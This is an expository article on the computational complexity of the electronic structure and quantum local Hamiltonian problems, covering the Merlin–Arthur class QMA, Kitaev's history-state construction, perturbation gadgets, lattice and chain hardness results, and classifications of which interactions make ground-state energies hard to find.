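# Computational complexity of the quantum many-body and electronic structure problems

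## The electronic structure problem and how computational difficulty is measured

The electronic structure problem is to find the lowest energy that a set of electrons can have in the electric field of atomic nuclei at fixed positions. Chemists compute this energy for many arrangements of the nuclei to work out what shape a molecule takes, how strongly its atoms hold together, and how much energy a reaction absorbs or releases. Much of materials science relies on the same calculation.

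The equation behind the electronic structure problem is about a century old. In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote in the *Proceedings of the Royal Society* that the physical laws for "a large part of physics and the whole of chemistry" were now completely known. The only difficulty, he wrote, was that applying them exactly leads to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". He recommended approximate methods, and chemists have been developing them ever since.

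Dirac's remark leaves open whether a good method exists that nobody has found, or whether no such method exists. In *Computational Complexity in Electronic Structure*, Whitfield, Love and Aspuru-Guzik (2012) suggest that the limits of chemists' methods could come from an inherent difficulty in simulating quantum systems rather than from a lack of ingenuity. Computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources any algorithm would need to solve them, makes this suggestion precise.

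### The Hamiltonian of the electrons

The possible energies of a quantum system are the eigenvalues of an operator, its Hamiltonian. The state with the lowest energy is the ground state. For a whole molecule, Cao, Romero and colleagues (2018), in *Quantum Chemistry in the Age of Quantum Computing*, write the Hamiltonian as a sum of five parts: the kinetic energy of the nuclei, the kinetic energy of the electrons, the attraction between nuclei and electrons, the repulsion among nuclei and the repulsion among electrons. A nucleus is thousands of times heavier than an electron, so chemists usually treat the nuclei as stationary point charges (the Born–Oppenheimer approximation). The first part then drops out, and the repulsion among nuclei becomes a constant to add at the end. For $N$ electrons and $K$ nuclei, this leaves the electronic Hamiltonian, which Lewin (2025), in *Some open mathematical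 problems concerning charged quantum particles*, gives in the form

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{\Delta_{x_j}}{2} \;-\; \sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{m=1}^{K} \frac{z_m}{|x_j - R_m|} \;+\; \sum_{1\le j<k\le N} \frac{1}{|x_j - x_k|}.$$

Here $x_j$ is the position of electron $j$, and $z_m$ and $R_m$ are the charge and position of nucleus $m$. The formula uses atomic units, so energies are in hartrees.

The first sum is the kinetic energy. The symbol $\Delta$ stands for second derivatives in the three directions of space, so a wavefunction that bends sharply has a high kinetic energy, which keeps the electrons from collapsing onto the nuclei. The second sum is the attraction of the electrons to the nuclei. Only this term differs between molecules with the same number of electrons. The third sum is the repulsion between each pair of electrons.

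The wavefunction must also change sign when two electrons exchange both position and spin, a rule that does not appear in the formula. As a result, two electrons of the same spin can never occupy the same orbital. The ground-state energy is the lowest point of the Hamiltonian's spectrum when the Hamiltonian is restricted to wavefunctions that obey this rule.

The third sum makes the problem hard because it makes each electron's behavior depend on where all the others are. Without it, $H$ would split into $N$ separate operators, each acting on one electron. Instead, the wavefunction has to be treated as a single function of $3N$ coordinates. For ten electrons, tabulating this function on a coarse grid of ten points per coordinate would take $10^{30}$ entries.

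### From an equation to a very large matrix

In practice nobody uses a grid of that kind. Chemists choose a basis set, a finite list of $M$ one-electron functions (orbitals), and describe the electrons only in terms of which orbitals they occupy. Counting an orbital with spin up and the same orbital with spin down as two entries in the list, the Hamiltonian becomes

$$H = \sum_{p,q} h_{pq}\, a_p^\dagger a_q \;+\; \sum_{p,q,r,s} h_{pqrs}\, a_p^\dagger a_q^\dagger a_r a_s .$$

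The operator $a_q$ removes an electron from orbital $q$, and $a_p^\dagger$ adds one to orbital $p$. The numbers $h_{pq}$ combine the electrons' kinetic energy and their attraction to the nuclei. The numbers $h_{pqrs}$ describe the repulsion between electrons, which moves them two at a time. A larger basis set brings the answer closer to that of the original equation but requires more computation.

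A problem with $M$ orbitals is specified by about $M^4$ coefficients, so a hundred orbitals need around a hundred million numbers, which fit on a laptop. The matrix that these coefficients define grows much faster. It has one row for each configuration, or way of distributing the electrons over the orbitals, and the ground state is in general a combination of all of them. For $n$ electrons in $n$ spatial orbitals, half with spin up and half with spin down, there are $\binom{n}{n/2}$ ways to place the electrons of each spin. The two placements are independent, so there are $\binom{n}{n/2}^2$ configurations.

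| Electrons and orbitals, $n$ | Configurations | Memory for one state, at 8 bytes per configuration |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63,504 | half a megabyte |
| 20 | about 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | about 270 gigabytes |
| 30 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | about 190 petabytes |
| 40 | about 1.9 × 10²² | about 150 billion terabytes |

Each extra electron, with its extra orbital, multiplies the number of configurations by nearly four, so a thousand times more memory makes room for only about five more electrons. Benzene has 42 electrons, and accurate calculations use several orbitals per electron rather than one. Solving the full matrix problem, which chemists call full configuration interaction, gives the exact answer within the basis set, but Cao and colleagues describe its storage requirements as prohibitive even for medium-sized molecules. Chemists mainly use it to check methods that need less computation.

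### Why a large space does not prove hardness

The size of the matrix does not by itself make the problem hard. Without the repulsion term, the electronic Hamiltonian still has $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ configurations for $n = 40$, but its ground state is easy to find. One can diagonalize the 40-by-40 matrix of one-electron coefficients, put two electrons into each of the twenty lowest orbitals and add up the energies, without ever constructing the large matrix.

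The Ising model, a simpler model from physics, has both easy and hard versions. Each of $N$ spins takes the value $+1$ or $-1$, and the energy is $-\sum J_{ij} S_i S_j$ over neighboring pairs, where each $J_{ij}$ is $0$, $+1$ or $-1$. A chain of 100 spins has about $10^{30}$ configurations, but finding one with the lowest energy is easy. The first spin is set to $+1$, and each later spin is given the value that minimizes the energy of its bond with the previous spin. After 99 steps every bond has its lowest possible energy, so no configuration can have a lower total.

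Now let the spins form loops. In a square with three bonds of $+1$ and one of $-1$, no assignment makes all four bonds favorable. In a lattice of many overlapping loops, the choice made in one place affects what is possible elsewhere, so the walk no longer works. A cleverer method might still work, so an argument for hardness has to cover methods that nobody has thought of. Whitfield and colleagues cite such an argument, Francisco Barahona's proof that the Ising problem on two stacked square layers is NP-hard, a term defined below.

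### Efficiency, precision and promises

Complexity theorists consider an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^5$. This criterion is crude, since an exponential-time algorithm can easily be faster than a polynomial-time one on small inputs. But it does not depend on which standard model of an ordinary computer is used, because these models can simulate one another with only polynomial overhead.

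Complexity theory mostly studies yes/no questions, such as whether the ground-state energy lies below some threshold. This restriction matters little, because asking the question with different thresholds gives an estimate of the energy itself. Each answer can halve the interval that contains the energy, so ten answers reduce an uncertainty of one hartree to about a thousandth of a hartree.

Deciding whether a ground-state energy lies below a threshold can require unlimited precision, because energies vary continuously and the true value may be arbitrarily close to the threshold. Whitfield and colleagues compare this to a student who must decide whether a substance's heat capacity is above a critical value. If the sample is extremely close to that value, the student may have to repeat the measurement for weeks. A reasonable instructor therefore promises that every sample is at least one joule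 per kelvin away from it. A promise problem includes a guarantee of this kind about its inputs. In the electronic version, the task is to decide, given the Hamiltonian's coefficients and two numbers $a < b$, whether the ground-state energy is below $a$ or above $b$, on the promise that one of these holds. If the promise is false, any answer is acceptable. The distance $b - a$, called the promise gap, measures the precision required.

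An energy gap means little without the overall scale of the energies. Whitfield and colleagues give the example of two Hamiltonians with ground-state energies of 17.7 and 17.6, which a tolerance of 0.5 cannot distinguish. Multiplying every term by ten changes the energies to 177 and 176, which the same tolerance can distinguish, although the physics is unchanged. Hardness theorems therefore limit how large the terms may be as well as how small the gap may be. Typically, the gap may shrink no faster than one over a polynomial in the system's size.

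Chemists use a fixed target called chemical accuracy, an energy error of about 1 kilocalorie per mole, or 1.6 thousandths of a hartree. This target matters for designing drugs and catalysts because reaction rates depend exponentially on energy barriers. At room temperature, an error of this size in a barrier changes the predicted rate about fivefold.

The target accuracy is strict relative to total electronic energies. Removing all the electrons from a carbon atom takes about 37.8 hartrees, but breaking a bond between carbon and hydrogen takes only about 0.16. The standard first approximation, Hartree–Fock, replaces the mixture of configurations with the best single one and typically recovers about 99% of the total energy, according to Whitfield and colleagues. For carbon, 1% of the total energy is more than twice the energy of that bond. Hartree–Fock is also a poor starting point for strongly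 correlated systems, in which no single configuration is close to the ground state.

### Provers and checkers

The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NP contains the problems whose yes-answers it can check in polynomial time when given a proof. Lance Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), uses the example of finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. No known method is much faster than trying every group of 300, but checking a proposed list of names only requires looking up 44,850 pairs.

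Complexity theorists describe NP in terms of a prover, Merlin, and a checker, Arthur. Merlin has unlimited computational power but cannot be trusted, while Arthur has only a polynomial-time computer. A problem is in NP if Merlin can send a proof that convinces Arthur whenever the answer is yes, and nothing he sends can convince Arthur when the answer is no. The Ising problem is in NP because Merlin can send a list of spins, and Arthur can compute the energy and compare it with the threshold. Merlin can therefore prove that a low-energy configuration exists, but he may have no short way to prove that none does.

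Giving Arthur a quantum computer produces two more classes. BQP, the quantum counterpart of P, contains the problems that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time with a small probability of error, which repetition can make as small as one likes. A quantum computer can hold a superposition of all the candidate solutions to a problem, but a measurement returns only one of them at random, so an algorithm has to exploit some structure in the problem to make the right one likely. Aaronson's blog therefore warns that quantum computers will not solve hard problems instantly by trying all solutions in parallel. A post there, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026), describes a result, proved by an AI in November 2026, that rules out one family of speedups that would not need such structure. For yes/no properties of long strings of random bits, quantum computers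 have at most a polynomial advantage in most cases.

QMA, for "quantum Merlin–Arthur", is the quantum counterpart of NP. Merlin's proof is a quantum state, which Arthur checks with a quantum computer. This matters for electrons because the natural proof that a molecule has a low ground-state energy is its ground state. The last row of the table above shows how large that state is when written out as numbers, but a quantum computer can hold it in 80 qubits, one for each spin in each of the 40 orbitals.

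Whitfield and colleagues sketch how Arthur would check the state Merlin sends. He translates the electronic Hamiltonian into one that acts on qubits and simulates how the state evolves in time, which quantum computers can do efficiently. A state of definite energy oscillates at a frequency proportional to that energy, so a Fourier transform of the evolution gives the energy. If Merlin cheats and sends some other state with the right number of electrons, the measurement still returns one of the system's energies, so the result cannot be lower than the ground-state energy, except by the small error of the measurement.

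The electronic structure problem in a finite basis set is therefore in QMA, which puts an upper bound on its difficulty. Arthur can check a ground state, but the argument does not provide a method for finding one.

### Reductions and completeness

Theorists show that a problem is hard by comparing it with other problems. A reduction from problem A to problem B is an efficient way to solve A using a solver for B, so it shows that B is at least as hard as A. To prove that the electronic structure problem is hard, one must therefore reduce another hard problem to it, not the reverse.

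Reductions come in two kinds, which Whitfield and colleagues illustrate with examples from thermodynamics. Suppose the task is to decide whether an ideal gas has a heat capacity at constant pressure below some value, but the available instrument measures only heat capacity at constant volume. The two differ by a known constant, so shifting the threshold turns each question about the first into a single question about the second. This is a Karp reduction. If the instrument instead measures internal energy at a chosen temperature, one has to use it at two temperatures and estimate the slope. This is a Turing reduction, which may call the solver repeatedly and compute with the answers in between.

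A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if it also belongs to the class. NP has tens of thousands of complete problems, among them finding groups of mutual friends, coloring maps with three colors and planning the shortest tour through a list of cities. An efficient algorithm for any one of them would give efficient algorithms for every problem in NP. Barahona's theorem shows that the layered Ising model is also NP-complete, which is much stronger evidence of its difficulty than the number of its configurations. QMA has complete problems too. The first was the local Hamiltonian problem, which Alexei Kitaev proved complete in 1999. The task is to find the ground-state energy of a sum of terms that each act on a few particles.

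These statements all concern the worst case. A problem counts as easy only if one algorithm solves every instance efficiently, and a hardness theorem does not show how many instances are difficult. Chemists tend to describe difficulty differently, and may say, for example, that the time a Hartree–Fock calculation takes grows as the cube of the number of basis functions. Whitfield and colleagues point out that this description leaves out calculations that fail to converge until somebody adjusts the settings by hand.

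### What is proved and what is conjectured

The reductions are theorems, as are the basic inclusions between complexity classes. P lies inside both NP and BQP, which both lie inside QMA. QMA lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

These classes are only conjectured to differ. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, that BQP differs from QMA, or even that P differs from PSPACE. Neither of the first two conjectures is known to imply the other. Calling a problem QMA-hard therefore means that if an efficient quantum algorithm solved every instance of it, BQP would equal QMA, and quantum computers could efficiently find the answer to every question whose answer they can efficiently check. Most theorists think that very unlikely. Fortnow wrote on the blog Computational Complexity in December 2026 that he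 believes P differs from NP but does not expect a human or machine to prove it in his lifetime.

AI systems produced proofs on two related questions in the fall of 2026, but neither result changes the status of these conjectures. In November, Anthropic released a proof, found by its model Claude, that VP differs from VNP. These classes are counterparts of P and NP for calculations that use only addition and multiplication. The proof does not settle whether P differs from NP because, according to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), an ordinary computer can manipulate zeros and ones in any way, and so has far more freedom to find shortcuts than a circuit that can only add and multiply.

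The other result was unexpected. In October, OpenAI announced that its models had generated a proof that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The hypothesis was a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP. It held that deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula takes time exponential in the number of variables, whereas P ≠ NP requires only that the time be more than polynomial. The new algorithm takes less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so it does not refute P ≠ NP.

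The refutation makes no difference to solving formulas in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that even the best version of the algorithm only does exhaustive search until the formula has at least $2^{131071}$ variables or clauses, more than any computer's memory could hold.

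## 1999 to 2025: finding ground-state energies of local Hamiltonians is QMA-complete

The first proofs that ground states can be hard to find concerned Ising spins. In 1982 Francisco Barahona asked whether the spins on a given lattice have a configuration with an energy below a given threshold, and found that small changes in the lattice can make this question easy or hard to answer. Zhang (2019) recounts in *Classification on the Computational Complexity of Spin Models* that Barahona gave a polynomial-time algorithm for every planar lattice without a magnetic field. A lattice is planar if it can be drawn on paper without any bonds crossing. Some faces of such a lattice are frustrated, like the square with a single −1 bond described earlier, and the algorithm finds the lowest-energy way to pair these faces. When the couplings between nearby spins are 0, +1 or −1, a modern version takes time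 roughly proportional to $n^{1.5}\log n$ for $n$ spins.

Adding a second layer to the lattice, the case Whitfield and colleagues cited, makes the problem NP-complete. *Spin-glass dynamics* (2024) points out that physicists still consider such a bilayer two-dimensional, although its bonds cross when it is drawn flat. Adding a magnetic field also makes the problem NP-complete, even if the lattice stays planar. Barahona proved this by a reduction from a graph problem.

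Suppose each vertex of a planar graph has three neighbors and carries a spin $S_i = \pm 1$. Let the energy of the $n$ spins be $\sum S_iS_j + \sum S_i$, where the first sum is over bonds and favors opposite spins, and the second is a field that favors $-1$. If $A$ is the set of spins with value $+1$ and $e(A)$ is the number of bonds with both ends in $A$, the energy is $n/2 - 4|A| + 4e(A)$. Removing one end of every such bond from $A$ eliminates all $e(A)$ bonds and takes out at most $e(A)$ spins, so it never raises the energy. The lowest energy is therefore $n/2 - 4\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the largest set of vertices with no two adjacent. Finding $\alpha$ is NP-hard for these graphs, so finding the ground-state energy is too.

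In this example, every bond has the same strength and every vertex has the same field, so the difficulty comes entirely from the shape of the graph. The difficulty is worst-case, since many planar graphs have an obvious largest set.

### The local Hamiltonian problem

An Ising configuration is a list of signs with a definite energy. Quantum Hamiltonians can also contain terms that flip spins, which make their ground states superpositions of many such lists. Alexei Kitaev defined the local Hamiltonian problem to study how much harder this makes finding the ground-state energy, and presented it in a lecture in Jerusalem in 1999.

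An instance consists of two thresholds $a < b$ and a Hamiltonian $H = H_1 + \dots + H_r$ on $n$ qubits, in which each term acts on at most $k$ qubits. The question and the promise are the same as in the electronic version. The terms have at most polynomial size, and the promise gap is at least one over a polynomial in $n$. "Local" means only that each term acts on few qubits, which may be far apart.

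*Quantum NP* (Aharonov and Naveh) shows how an NP problem can be written as a local Hamiltonian problem. A logical clause such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$" fails for only one assignment, 001. The corresponding three-qubit term adds one unit of energy to 001 and nothing to the other seven assignments. The total energy equals the number of violated clauses, so it is zero exactly when some assignment satisfies them all. The local Hamiltonian problem is therefore NP-hard. Kitaev proved that it is QMA-complete when terms may act on five qubits. *QMA-complete problems* (Bookatz, 2012) compares this result to the Cook–Levin theorem, which began the study of NP-completeness by showing that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied is NP-complete.

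### Checking a ground state

One half of Kitaev's theorem is that the problem belongs to QMA. As with electrons, Merlin sends the ground state. The check described earlier would also work, but Kitaev's is simpler. Arthur picks one of the $r$ terms at random and measures only that term.

Suppose each term is scaled so that its energies lie between 0 and 1. Arthur can then measure the chosen term so that he rejects with probability equal to its average energy. Averaged over the choice of term, he accepts a state of energy $E$ with probability $1 - E/r$. If the ground-state energy is below $a$, Merlin can send a state that Arthur accepts with probability at least $1 - a/r$. If it is above $b$, Arthur accepts any state with probability at most $1 - b/r$. These bounds differ by at least one over a polynomial, so Arthur can distinguish the two cases with polynomially many repetitions.

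Repetition needs care, because a measurement disturbs the state and quantum mechanics does not allow Arthur to copy it beforehand. He has to ask Merlin for many copies, which a dishonest Merlin might entangle. Aharonov and Naveh explain why entanglement does not help Merlin. Whatever the earlier measurements gave, the next copy is still in some state, and no state has an energy below the ground-state energy.

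### Turning a computation into a ground state

To prove hardness, Kitaev had to translate every problem in QMA into a question about the ground-state energy of a Hamiltonian. Each such problem comes with a checking circuit, a sequence of $T$ gates $U_1, \dots, U_T$ that Arthur applies to Merlin's proof $\xi$ and some work qubits that start at zero. At the end he measures one qubit and accepts if it is 1. The Hamiltonian must have a low ground-state energy if some proof makes Arthur accept, and a higher one if none does.

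The Cook–Levin proof writes the history of an ordinary computer's computation as a table with one row per time step. Each entry depends only on a few entries in the row above, so a logical formula made of small clauses can express that every step is correct.

Aharonov and Naveh explain why a quantum version cannot simply place the states of successive steps side by side. Two states of many qubits can differ completely in their overall entanglement and still look identical on every group of five qubits. A sum of five-qubit terms assigns them the same energy, so it cannot detect that one of them is wrong. Kitaev's solution, based on an idea of Richard Feynman's, was to put the steps into a superposition and label each one with the reading of a clock. Let $\psi_0$ be the proof $\xi$ together with the work qubits at zero, and let $\psi_t = U_t\psi_{t-1}$ be the state after $t$ gates. The superposition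 is

$$|\eta\rangle = \frac{|\psi_0\rangle|0\rangle + |\psi_1\rangle|1\rangle + \dots + |\psi_T\rangle|T\rangle}{\sqrt{T+1}} .$$

This is the history state. It works because in a superposition such as $(|\alpha\rangle|0\rangle + |\beta\rangle|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$, measuring the labelling qubit alone gives information about the overlap between $|\alpha\rangle$ and $|\beta\rangle$, however many qubits those states have.

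The Hamiltonian has three parts. In the notation below, $\langle t|$ extracts the state of the computing qubits when the clock reads $t$, while $|t\rangle\langle t|$ keeps the part of the whole state with that reading and removes the rest. In a form equivalent to that of Kempe and Regev, in *3-Local Hamiltonian is QMA-complete*, the parts are

$$H_{\rm in} = \sum_{i} |1\rangle\langle 1|_i\otimes|0\rangle\langle 0|, \qquad H_{\rm out} = |0\rangle\langle 0|_1\otimes|T\rangle\langle T|,$$

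$$H_{\rm prop} = \frac12\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_t^\dagger D_t, \qquad D_t = I\otimes\langle t| - U_t\otimes\langle t{-}1| .$$

The input term sums over the work qubits and adds energy if any of them is 1 when the clock reads 0. The output term adds energy if the output qubit is 0 when the clock reads $T$, meaning the circuit rejected. The propagation term adds energy if the state at time $t$ differs from the result of applying gate $U_t$ to the state at time $t-1$. The operator $D_t$ takes the difference between these two states, and the energy added is half the squared length of that difference, which is zero at every step of a correct history.

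### A circuit with one gate

With $T = 1$ the clock is a single qubit. If the computation starts in a state $\psi$, the history state is $(|\psi\rangle|0\rangle + U|\psi\rangle|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Listing the part at time 0 first and the part at time 1 second, the propagation term is

$$H_{\rm prop} = \frac12\begin{pmatrix} I & -U^\dagger \\ -U & I\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row maps the pair $(\psi, U\psi)$ to $\psi - U^\dagger U\psi$, which is zero because $U^\dagger$ undoes $U$. The bottom row gives $-U\psi + U\psi$, which is also zero. If Merlin replaces $U\psi$ with another state $\varphi$, the energy becomes $\tfrac14\lVert\varphi - U\psi\rVert^2$, which grows with the distance between $\varphi$ and the correct result.

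Now let the circuit have one work qubit, which starts at 0 and is also the output. If the gate is NOT, the qubit ends at 1 and the circuit accepts. The history state is $(|0\rangle|0\rangle + |1\rangle|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. All three terms have zero energy in this state and none can be negative, so the ground-state energy is zero.

If the gate does nothing, the qubit ends at 0 and the circuit rejects. When the qubit is 0, the Hamiltonian acts on the two clock readings as the matrix

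$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 & -1/2 \\ -1/2 & 3/2 \end{pmatrix},$$

where the extra 1 in the lower corner comes from the output term. Its lowest eigenvalue is $1 - 1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.29. The case in which the qubit is 1 gives the same value, with the penalty at the start instead of the end. Deciding whether the ground-state energy is 0 or at least 0.29 is therefore the same as deciding whether the circuit accepts.

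The ground state for the rejecting circuit has about 85% of its weight at time 0, where there is no penalty, and 15% at time 1. This uneven split slightly violates the propagation term but avoids most of the output penalty.

### Why the promise gap shrinks

A longer circuit makes such compromises easier, because the weight can fall off gradually over more steps. For a circuit of $T$ gates that all do nothing, the lowest energy is $1 - \cos\frac{\pi}{2(T+1)}$. This is about 0.010 for 10 gates and 0.00012 for 100, so it falls roughly as $1/T^2$.

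Kitaev's general bound, as Aharonov and Naveh present it, has two factors. The first is the least energy that a state can have if it is entirely unlike a correct history. After a change of basis that removes the gates, the propagation term becomes the matrix of a random walk on a line of $T+1$ points. A walker needs about $T^2$ steps to spread over such a line, and correspondingly the lowest nonzero energy of $H_{\rm prop}$ is at least $1/(2(T+1)^2)$. The second factor arises because a history state spreads its weight evenly over all times. Only a fraction $1/(T+1)$ of the weight is at the start and the same at the end, the only times at which the input and output terms act. Together the factors show that if the circuit rejects every proof, the ground-state energy is at least

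$$\frac{1}{4(T+1)^3}.$$

If the circuit accepts some proof with probability $1-\varepsilon$, the ground-state energy is at most $\varepsilon/(T+1)$, and Arthur can make $\varepsilon$ exponentially small by repeating his check. The promise gap is therefore about $1/T^3$. Since $T$ is polynomial in the size of the original problem, the gap is at least inverse polynomial, as the definition requires, which completes the proof.

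The theorem thus concerns precise estimates of the energy. It does not show that estimating the energy to within 1% of the total is hard, because an estimate that rough would not distinguish the two cases. The quantum PCP conjecture is that the problem remains QMA-hard even when the allowed error is some fixed fraction of the total energy.

### From five-body to two-body terms

Each term acts on up to five qubits because of how the clock is encoded. A clock that stores the time as a binary number needs about $\log T$ qubits, and a term that acts on all of them is not local. Kitaev instead used $T$ clock qubits and wrote time $t$ as $t$ ones followed by zeros. Each step then changes 100 to 110 at exactly one place, so a term can identify the step from three neighboring clock qubits. A gate acts on up to two more qubits, which makes five. Patterns in which a 0 comes before a 1 do not represent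 a time, so an additional term raises their energy.

Electrons repel each other in pairs, and the electronic Hamiltonian contains no term that acts on five particles together. A theorem about five-body terms might therefore have had no bearing on physics.

Kempe and Regev reduced the number of qubits per term to three by having each propagation term flip a single clock qubit regardless of its neighbors' states. Aharonov and Naveh had described the obstacle to this, which is that the flip can turn a valid clock pattern such as 11100000 into an invalid one such as 11100100. Kempe and Regev raised the energy of invalid patterns by a factor of $T^{12}$, so that low-energy states contain almost none of them. Within the space of valid patterns, a single-qubit flip has the same effect as Kitaev's three-qubit clock term.

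Kempe, Kitaev and Regev then proved in *The Complexity of the Local Hamiltonian Problem* that the problem is QMA-complete even when each term acts on at most two qubits. This is the best possible, because with one-qubit terms each qubit can be put in its own lowest-energy state, which makes the problem easy. They gave two proofs. One keeps the clock and surrounds each two-qubit gate with extra gates that change the sign of the state if a particular qubit is 1. The signs at two nearby times then differ exactly when the two qubits differ, so a term acting only on two clock qubits can detect a relation between two computing qubits.

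Their second proof introduced the perturbation gadget, which later work used far more. The aim is to imitate a three-body term $-6B_1B_2B_3$, where each $B_i$ acts on one qubit, using only two-body terms. The gadget adds three extra qubits and works as follows:

- Strong couplings between the extra qubits give them energy zero if all three agree (000 or 111) and a very high energy $\delta^{-3}$ otherwise, where $\delta$ is a small number.
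- For each $i$, a weaker coupling of strength $\delta^{-2}$ applies $B_i$ to an original qubit and at the same time flips extra qubit $i$.
- One flip leads to a state of very high energy, so the system can only pass through it on the way back to agreement. It can flip the same qubit back, or it can flip all three in turn.
- Flipping a qubit and then flipping it back contributes an energy of order $\delta^{-4}/\delta^{-3} = \delta^{-1}$. An added term cancels this.
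- Flipping all three applies $B_1$, $B_2$ and $B_3$ together, with a strength of $(\delta^{-2})^3/(\delta^{-3})^2 = 1$. The flips can occur in six orders, which gives the factor of 6.

The remaining error is of order $\delta$. All the gadgets have to act simultaneously, since adding them one after another would make the strengths grow exponentially.

For an error of about 1%, $\delta$ is around 0.01, so the gadget needs couplings of about a million and ten thousand to produce one of strength one. *Perturbation Gadgets* (2018) notes that the energy scales grow with both the precision required and the range of the interaction. The two-body theorem thus answered the objection about five-body forces, but its instances contain interactions of enormously different strengths that must be set precisely.

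### Qubits on a lattice and particles on a line

In those instances, any two qubits may interact. Oliveira and Terhal proved in *The complexity of quantum spin systems on a two-dimensional square lattice* that the problem remains QMA-complete when each qubit interacts only with its nearest neighbors on a two-dimensional grid.

They began by rearranging the checking circuit. Its qubits sit in a row, and only one gate from the original circuit acts on them before they all swap places with a fresh row above, where the next gate acts. The active site moves along one row and returns during the swaps, so its path winds upward. No site takes part in more than three operations, and the clock qubits can lie along this path, so every term of Kitaev's Hamiltonian involves only qubits that are close together.

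Gadgets then break these terms into two-qubit terms and remove crossings between bonds. Oliveira and Terhal's gadgets make two qubits interact through an extra qubit, an idea taken from superexchange, in which two spins in a real material influence each other through a particle between them. The resulting lattice of qubits was the starting point for the 2009 hardness proof for the Hubbard model with a magnetic field that varies from site to site. The Hubbard model is a simplified model of electrons in a solid.

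Oliveira and Terhal thought it unlikely that the problem would also be QMA-complete for a chain of qubits. The lowest energy of a chain of Ising spins is easy to find by moving along the chain and recording the lowest energy so far for each possible state of the latest spin. The same method works for classical particles with any fixed number of states. Many physicists expected quantum chains to be manageable too, since numerical methods for them work very well.

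Dorit Aharonov, Daniel Gottesman, Sandy Irani and Julia Kempe proved that finding the ground-state energy of a chain can nevertheless be QMA-complete if the particles have enough internal states. The thesis *Entanglement Theory and the Quantum Simulation of Many-Body Physics* (2008) calls the result surprising because it contrasts sharply with classical chains. A line has no room for a separate clock beside the computing qubits, so the proof records time in the pattern of particle states along the chain. Each particle has some states that carry a qubit and others that mark whether the computation has already passed or has yet to arrive.

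The construction needed twelve states per particle, and *The Local Hamiltonian problem on a line with eight states is QMA-complete* (2013) reduced this to eight. These chains showed that hardness does not require a complicated spatial arrangement. They are still artificial in other ways, since their particles have more states than an electron's spin and the interaction changes from one bond to the next. Their spectral gaps also shrink as the chains grow, whereas chains whose gap stays constant are tractable.

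### Which interactions are hard

All of these proofs let the theorist choose the interactions. A physicist usually has one kind, set by the material, and can at most vary its strength. Toby Cubitt and Ashley Montanaro, in *Complexity classification of local Hamiltonian problems* (2013), therefore asked which kinds are hard. One fixes a list of interactions on one or two qubits, and an instance may apply them to any qubits with any positive or negative strengths. Every such list falls into one of four classes:

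- If the list contains only one-qubit terms, the problem is in P.
- If rotating all the qubits in the same way makes every term diagonal, the model is an Ising model in disguise, and the problem is NP-complete.
- If such a rotation reduces the two-qubit parts to Ising couplings but leaves one-qubit terms that flip spins, the problem is equivalent to the Ising model in a transverse field. It is complete for StoqMA, a class between NP and QMA. Its Hamiltonians have ground states without negative amplitudes, so they resemble probability distributions.
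- In every other case the problem is QMA-complete.

An interaction picked at random almost certainly belongs to the last class, as does the Heisenberg interaction, the standard model of the coupling between neighboring spins in a magnet. The problem is therefore hard even for ordinary interactions, although the instances still need strengths that vary from pair to pair. Cubitt and Montanaro could restrict this variation in some cases. On a square lattice with two kinds of coupling, all couplings of each kind can have the same strength if the field on each qubit can be adjusted individually.

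The theorem also allows an instance to mix positive and negative strengths, whereas in many magnets all the couplings have the same sign. Piddock and Montanaro (2015), in *The complexity of antiferromagnetic interactions and 2D lattices*, showed that the Heisenberg model is QMA-complete even if every coupling is antiferromagnetic, meaning that it favors opposite spins. They also showed that nearly all the hard interactions remain hard on a square lattice when the signs may vary. Their proof for a triangular lattice with only positive strengths covers every interaction that is hard with positive strengths without the lattice restriction, except the antiferromagnetic Heisenberg interaction.

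Marwaha and Sud (2026), in *A complexity phase transition at the EPR Hamiltonian*, found that for a single symmetric interaction with positive strengths, the difficulty of the problem depends on where the singlet lies among the interaction's energy levels. The singlet is the one joint state of two qubits that changes sign when they trade places. The other three, the symmetric states, do not. In the paper's simplest family, the interaction gives the singlet an energy of $-s$, one of the symmetric states $-1$, and the other two zero.

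| Value of $s$ | Position of the singlet | Difficulty of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Lowest level | QMA-complete |
| Exactly 1 | Tied for lowest | NP-complete |
| Between 0 and 1 | Second lowest | StoqMA-complete |
| 0 or below | Level with the two zero-energy states, or above them | No harder than the case $s = 0$ |

Marwaha and Sud conjecture that an ordinary computer with access to random numbers can efficiently solve the case $s = 0$, which would put the boundary between easy and hard exactly at that value.

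### The same interaction everywhere

The most persistent objection is that crystals are periodic, whereas the hard instances above encode the checking circuit in couplings or fields that vary from place to place. If every pair of neighbors interacts identically, there seems to be no way to encode the circuit. Zhang argued that for the Ising model on a fixed lattice with uniform couplings and a uniform field, the whole input consists of three numbers, so it makes little sense to ask whether the model is NP-complete.

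Gottesman and Irani used the same fixed interaction for every pair of neighbors on a chain, left only the chain's length $n$ free, and encoded the instance in the binary digits of $n$. The ground state encodes the history of a computation that first works out $n$ and then runs the checking circuit with its digits as input.

Twenty binary digits are enough to specify a chain of a million particles, so the input is exponentially shorter than the system it describes. An algorithm that is efficient in the usual physical sense, taking time polynomial in the number of particles, takes time exponential in the length of the input. The appropriate class is therefore QMA_EXP, which is defined like QMA except that Merlin's proof and Arthur's circuit may be exponentially large. Finding the ground-state energy of Gottesman and Irani's chain is QMA_EXP-complete.

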